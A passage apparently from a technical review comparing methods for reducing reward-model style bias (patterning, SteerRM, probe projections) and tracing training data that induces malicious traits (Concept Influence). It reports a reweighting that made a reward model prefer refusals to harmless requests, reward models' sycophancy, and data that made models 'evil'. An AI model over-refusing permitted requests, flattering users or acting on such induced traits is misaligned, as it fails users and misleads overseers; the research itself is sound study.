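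Patterning uses this table in reverse. The researchers specify a target *t*, a list of desired changes in the losses, and look for the smallest change in training weights that should produce it. If *χ* is the table, with a row per split and a column per training pair, its pseudo-inverse gives each pair *j* the score

*sⱼ* = *χⱼ*ᵀ·(*χχ*ᵀ)⁻¹·*t*,

where *χⱼ* is the pair's column. The pair's new weight is 1 + α*sⱼ*, with α setting the strength of the intervention. The matrix (*χχ*ᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for splits whose losses respond to the same pairs.

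Take four training pairs and two splits, with a target of +1 for the Easy loss and −1 for the Hard loss:

| Training pair | Easy susceptibility | Hard susceptibility | Score | Weight, α = 1 | Weight, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is longer but no better | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chosen answer is short and correct, rejected one long and wrong | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
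| Chosen answer is clearly better | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge chose the worse answer | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each susceptibility by its pair's score and summing the products gives +1 for Easy and −1 for Hard, as required. The scores don't increase the weight of the clearly better answer or reduce the weight of the judge's mistake, because this target concerns the balance between the splits, not the overall quality of the data.

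At α = 3, one weight is negative. Wang and colleagues handle such pairs by swapping the chosen and rejected answers and using the weight's absolute value. They call this a heuristic because the swap also changes how strongly the pair affects training. If the model scores the originally chosen answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the swapped pair has about 7.4 times the intended effect. The weights were negative for 5.3% of pairs in one main experiment and 18.1% in the other.

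The first experiment used three observables, the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits, with target changes of (2, −1, −2). The second used fifteen, one for each split in each of five categories, counting safety prompts that call for a refusal separately from those that call for an answer. Its target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by equal amounts in each category, leaving the Normal loss unchanged. Both targets specify changes about as large as the losses themselves, but susceptibilities are reliable only for much smaller changes. The theory therefore gives only a direction, which has to be tested by retraining.

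### Results of retraining

The table gives averages over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models. Wang and colleagues calculated the weights only on the 9B model and reused them for the other models.

| Model | Observables | Easy | Normal | Hard | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 87.6 → 73.6% | 70.6 → 69.1% | 42.4 → 56.6% | −1.4 |
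| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 87.6 → 82.0% | 70.6 → 71.2% | 42.4 → 52.6% | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 85.8 → 68.1% | 67.2 → 65.9% | 41.5 → 57.6% | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 85.8 → 76.5% | 67.2 → 65.2% | 41.5 → 49.9% | −6.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 | 87.7 → 71.7% | 71.2 → 69.9% | 44.3 → 57.9% | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 87.7 → 86.6% | 71.2 → 71.6% | 44.3 → 51.0% | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 86.2 → 84.2% | 71.5 → 71.2% | 46.6 → 49.4% | −0.6 |
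| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 86.2 → 82.4% | 71.5 → 69.4% | 46.6 → 48.5% | −4.8 |

With three observables, the 9B model gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy. Some loss on Easy is unavoidable, because style had been helping the model there. Normal accuracy, a better measure of how well the model judges content, fell by 1.5 points. With fifteen observables, accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard, fell by 5.6 on Easy, and rose by 0.6 on Normal, which is close to the standard error of 0.5. Patterning made the model depend less on style, but there is little sign that it made the model better at recognising correct answers.

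The weights worked about as well on the smaller and larger Gemma models. On Llama, the three-observable weights raised Hard accuracy by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. If the weights only identified which pairs teach a preference for style, they should have helped Llama too, so they must depend partly on the Gemma family or on training details that also differed, such as the learning rate.

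The three-observable weights tend to be lower when the chosen answer is longer, but the correlation is only −0.23. To check whether the weights simply reflected a preference for short answers, Wang and colleagues built weights from the difference in length alone, scaled to match the patterning weights. Retraining with these raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3%, so the model now favoured plain answers. It also lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. The researchers did not tune the length-only weights, so a milder version might have done better.

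The weights that patterning gave different parts of the Skywork data suggest why it differs from a length rule. It upweighted OffsetBias, a set of pairs designed to counteract style bias. According to their susceptibilities, upweighting these pairs would, on average, raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss in four of the five categories. Patterning reduced the weight of Magpie Ultra, in which the rejected answers come from a model without chat training and sometimes contain stray formatting codes. Those pairs help the reward model overall but help it more on Easy than on Hard, so this target penalizes them, as it would any useful pair that mostly teaches an easy distinction.

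### A safety failure traced to its training pairs

The three-observable weights reduced accuracy most on the harmless questions with alarming wording, from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy comparisons and from 92.2% to 75.4% on Normal ones. The model had become much more likely to prefer a refusal to a useful answer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that a length penalty would weaken the effect of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a brief refusal. Using a list of typical refusal phrases, they found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer had more than twice as many words. One such prompt asked for a story in which two characters quietly put out a campfire. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole collection. For the 27% with negative weights, the two answers were swapped during retraining, which taught the model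 to prefer the refusal.

Length accounts for about 60% of the reduction, since pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56. The rest was specific to refusals.

To test the explanation, the researchers set all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons for these questions rose to 83.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly more than before, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was unchanged. This is strong evidence that these pairs caused most of the loss on the Easy comparisons, because it comes from retraining rather than from reading examples.

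It also shows how a correction for one cue can affect a judgement about the user's intent. These pairs taught the reward model to favour answering harmless requests that look harmful, but their chosen answers were also longer, so a length correction would work against them. The fifteen-observable target largely avoided the problem by treating these questions as a separate category, and it lost only 1.7 points on their Easy comparisons. Its larger loss on RewardBench 2 suggests that it caused damage elsewhere.

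### Removing format features with SteerRM

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces style bias without retraining. The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers that differ only in Markdown formatting. They ran both versions through a reward model and used a public SAE to measure each feature's average activation over the tokens. They then scored features by how strongly and consistently Markdown raised their activation, and selected the top ten from the first ten layers.

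When the reward model scores a new answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero and replaces the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Some of the effect may come from the reconstruction, which alone changed scores by an average of 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. One selected feature is active on the double asterisks that mark bold text, and another on headings and code blocks in software documentation. Such features are easier to find than an intent because the cue consists of particular symbols.

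Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points, while Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal by 1.0. Tulu gained the most on Hard, 10.3 points, and lost 5.5 on Easy. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues selected the features for another model, Skywork, using examples from RM-Bench itself, and Hard accuracy rose by 13.2 points.

Wang and colleagues cite 13.2 points as SteerRM's strongest result, but Sun and colleagues report larger gains from applying features selected on Skywork to other reward models. URM, one of these models, gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 11.2 on Easy, and its overall accuracy rose slightly. Tulu gained 28.4 points on Hard but lost 37.7 on Easy and 10.4 on Normal. Tulu was then more accurate on Hard than on Easy, so its gain on Hard partly reflects a new preference for plain answers. A result on Hard is therefore difficult to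 interpret without the results on Easy and Normal.

### Comparing the two methods

The gap between Easy and Hard shrinks by the gain on Hard plus the loss on Easy. That is 28.2 points (14.2 + 14.0) for patterning with three observables, and 15.8 points for both patterning with fifteen (10.2 + 5.6) and SteerRM on Tulu (10.3 + 5.5).

| Intervention | Reward model | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction | Share of gap closed |
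|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 3 observables | Gemma 2 9B | 45.2 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 62% |
| Patterning, 15 observables | Gemma 2 9B | 45.2 | 29.4 | 15.8 | 35% |
| SteerRM, generated pairs | Tulu | 58.0 | 42.2 | 15.8 | 27% |
| SteerRM, RM-Bench pairs | Skywork | 41.6 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 48% |

The table cannot show which method works better, because neither study applied both to the same reward model. The two reductions are equal by coincidence, and they start from different gaps in different base models. The Tulu result is also the best of SteerRM's six main results, which had an average reduction of 12.4 points.

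The methods also had different access to the benchmark. Patterning's observables are losses on RM-Bench, and Wang and colleagues chose the three-observable target and its strength after trying several and checking the RM-Bench results. They never trained on the benchmark's answers, and the target contains only three or fifteen numbers, which leaves little room to memorise individual prompts, but the gains may still be smaller on new prompts. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, because they consulted it when choosing targets. SteerRM's main setting used generated pairs to select the features, so its results are closer to a held-out test. The 13.2-point result is the fairer comparison with patterning, because both used RM-Bench.

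A better test would split RM-Bench by prompt, use one half to set the patterning target or select SAE features, and measure the results on the other half. Both methods would have to start from the same reward model.

The methods also seem to act on different cues. SteerRM removes features for Markdown, but one of the three Hard comparisons differs in length and not in formatting. The three-observable weights correlate with length. Their correlations with lists and headings are weak and nearly disappear among pairs of similar length. Using both might therefore close more of the gap than either alone.

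SteerRM needs less compute than patterning because it reuses existing SAEs. Patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors to estimate the susceptibilities, plus a full retraining for each target. Collecting better data can achieve much more than either method. Wang and colleagues reproduce results for a Llama-based reward model whose developers drew on a pool of 40 million preference pairs. It scored 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. Its high Normal accuracy shows that it is also much better at judging content.

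### Removing a cue or offsetting it

A smaller gap does not show that a reward model has stopped using a cue. Suppose a model gives every detailed answer an extra point. One intervention removes that point, while another keeps it but subtracts a point from every answer over 300 words. If all the detailed answers in the benchmark exceed 300 words, both interventions close the gap completely. On other data, the model would still favour a detailed 200-word answer after the second intervention, and it would penalise a long answer that was not detailed.

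Results for separate categories can help distinguish the two. Under three-observable patterning, the gaps changed very unevenly:

| Category | Gap before | 3 observables | 15 observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 46.5 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.6 |
| Safety, should answer | 21.4 | −36.9 | 9.9 |

The gap almost vanished in chat, stayed the same in code and reversed in both safety categories, so the overall figure averages opposite biases. This pattern fits a general penalty on length better than the removal of a style preference. Detailed correct answers are almost nine times as long as short ones in chat but only about 25% longer in code, so a length penalty would have less effect in code. The fifteen-observable target left a larger total gap but did not reverse the gap in any category, which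 may be preferable if the aim is to ignore style.

Selecting training data to avoid length bias can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on mathematics by comparing short and padded correct answers with wrong ones. Several recent models whose developers had selected data this way penalised padding. One of them, an 8B Llama model from the second Skywork series, is still more accurate on RM-Bench when the correct answer has the richer style (97.0% on Easy) than when the wrong answer does (86.5% on Hard). The same reward model can therefore appear to favour or penalise length depending on the test.

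*One Bias After Another* also contains the most thorough attempt to remove such biases with probes. The researchers take the difference between the mean final-layer activations for padded and short correct answers, scale it to a unit vector *p*, and project *p* out of each activation *h*. If the reward is a linear function *u·h*, this subtracts (*u·p*)·(*p·h*), the part of the reward that comes from *p*. Information about length in other directions can still affect the reward.

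The projection reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and answer length from 0.076 to 0.007 across five reward models, measured on new mathematics questions with 64 candidate answers each. The highest-scoring candidate was correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar projections reduced biases against expressions of uncertainty and in favour of answers in certain positions.

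The method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they preferred the user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63% of cases. Projecting out a direction for agreement could not reduce this preference without also reducing justified agreement or causing other problems. Agreeing with a user who is right looks the same on the surface as agreeing with one who is wrong, so separating the two requires judging whether the user is right.

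These experiments did not use RM-Bench, and no other study appears to report results for a probe projection on it. The nearest result is a baseline in *SteerRM*, where Sun and colleagues subtracted the average activation difference between Markdown and plain answers from the activations at each selected layer. On Skywork, this lowered Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8%, raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, and lowered Normal accuracy to 54.0%, near chance. Average accuracy on the six models was between 48% and 60%.

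Sun and colleagues conclude that debiasing requires sparse features, but their baseline is a poor substitute for a projection. It subtracts the same vector from every answer, even those without any Markdown, which can push plain answers far outside the normal range. A projection removes only as much of the direction as each activation contains. It will remain unclear whether SAE features have an advantage over a probe here until someone tests a projection on RM-Bench with the same reward models.

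### Finding the data behind a harmful trait

Developers may also want to find the training examples that make a model malicious, a trait that is harder to specify than length. Influence functions can help, but the examples they find often share the test question's words rather than its meaning. According to *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the research organisation FAR.AI, this makes influence functions poorly suited to traits that can appear in many different wordings.

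Their alternative replaces the loss on the test answer with the model's activation along a chosen direction *v*, which can come from a probe or an SAE feature. The influence of a training example is then

∇(*v·h*)ᵀ·*H*⁻¹·∇ℓ,

where *h* is the activation on the test text, ℓ is the loss on the training example, and *H* again describes the curvature of the loss. The result estimates how training on the example affects the trait's direction and not the probability of particular words.

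In one case, a Qwen model trained on malicious opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by SAE feature and ranked the groups by influence. Ordinary influence functions put features for legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences near the top. When they used a direction for an "evil" persona instead, features for slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime ranked near the top, and most of those features' influence came from the malicious half of the training data.

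The legal terms plausibly reflect the answer's wording, but shared vocabulary cannot explain the whole list, because cooking appears in neither the question nor the answer. The groups that Concept Influence found are also topics. A history of slavery could activate the first feature even if its writer had no malice. In this example, the concept direction therefore finds data more closely associated with the trait, but it does not separate a malicious aim from the subjects that malicious texts tend to discuss.

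Retraining gives better evidence. Kowal and colleagues used four training sets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad examples were malicious opinions in one set, and dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics in the others. They scored the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were. Concept Influence gave the clearest separation on all four sets. Training on the full insecure-code set produced an evil score of only about 1%, but Kowal and colleagues report that training on a small subset with high influence scores raised it to about 10%.

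They also tested Vector Filter, a linear probe that scores each training example by its activation along *v*. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence, and did well when the bad examples resembled the trait, as malicious opinions do. It sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics. A wrong calculation does not look evil, even if training on it can make a model behave worse, so these examples are conflict cases for a method that scores data by its content. Concept Influence still worked because it estimates how training on an example affects the model.

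Vector Filter, which needs little compute, was the best method on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. Training on all the English data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Toxic messages in such a collection are often recognizable from their wording, so a vocabulary-based filter might have done as well. Comparing the two filters would show how much the concept direction adds.
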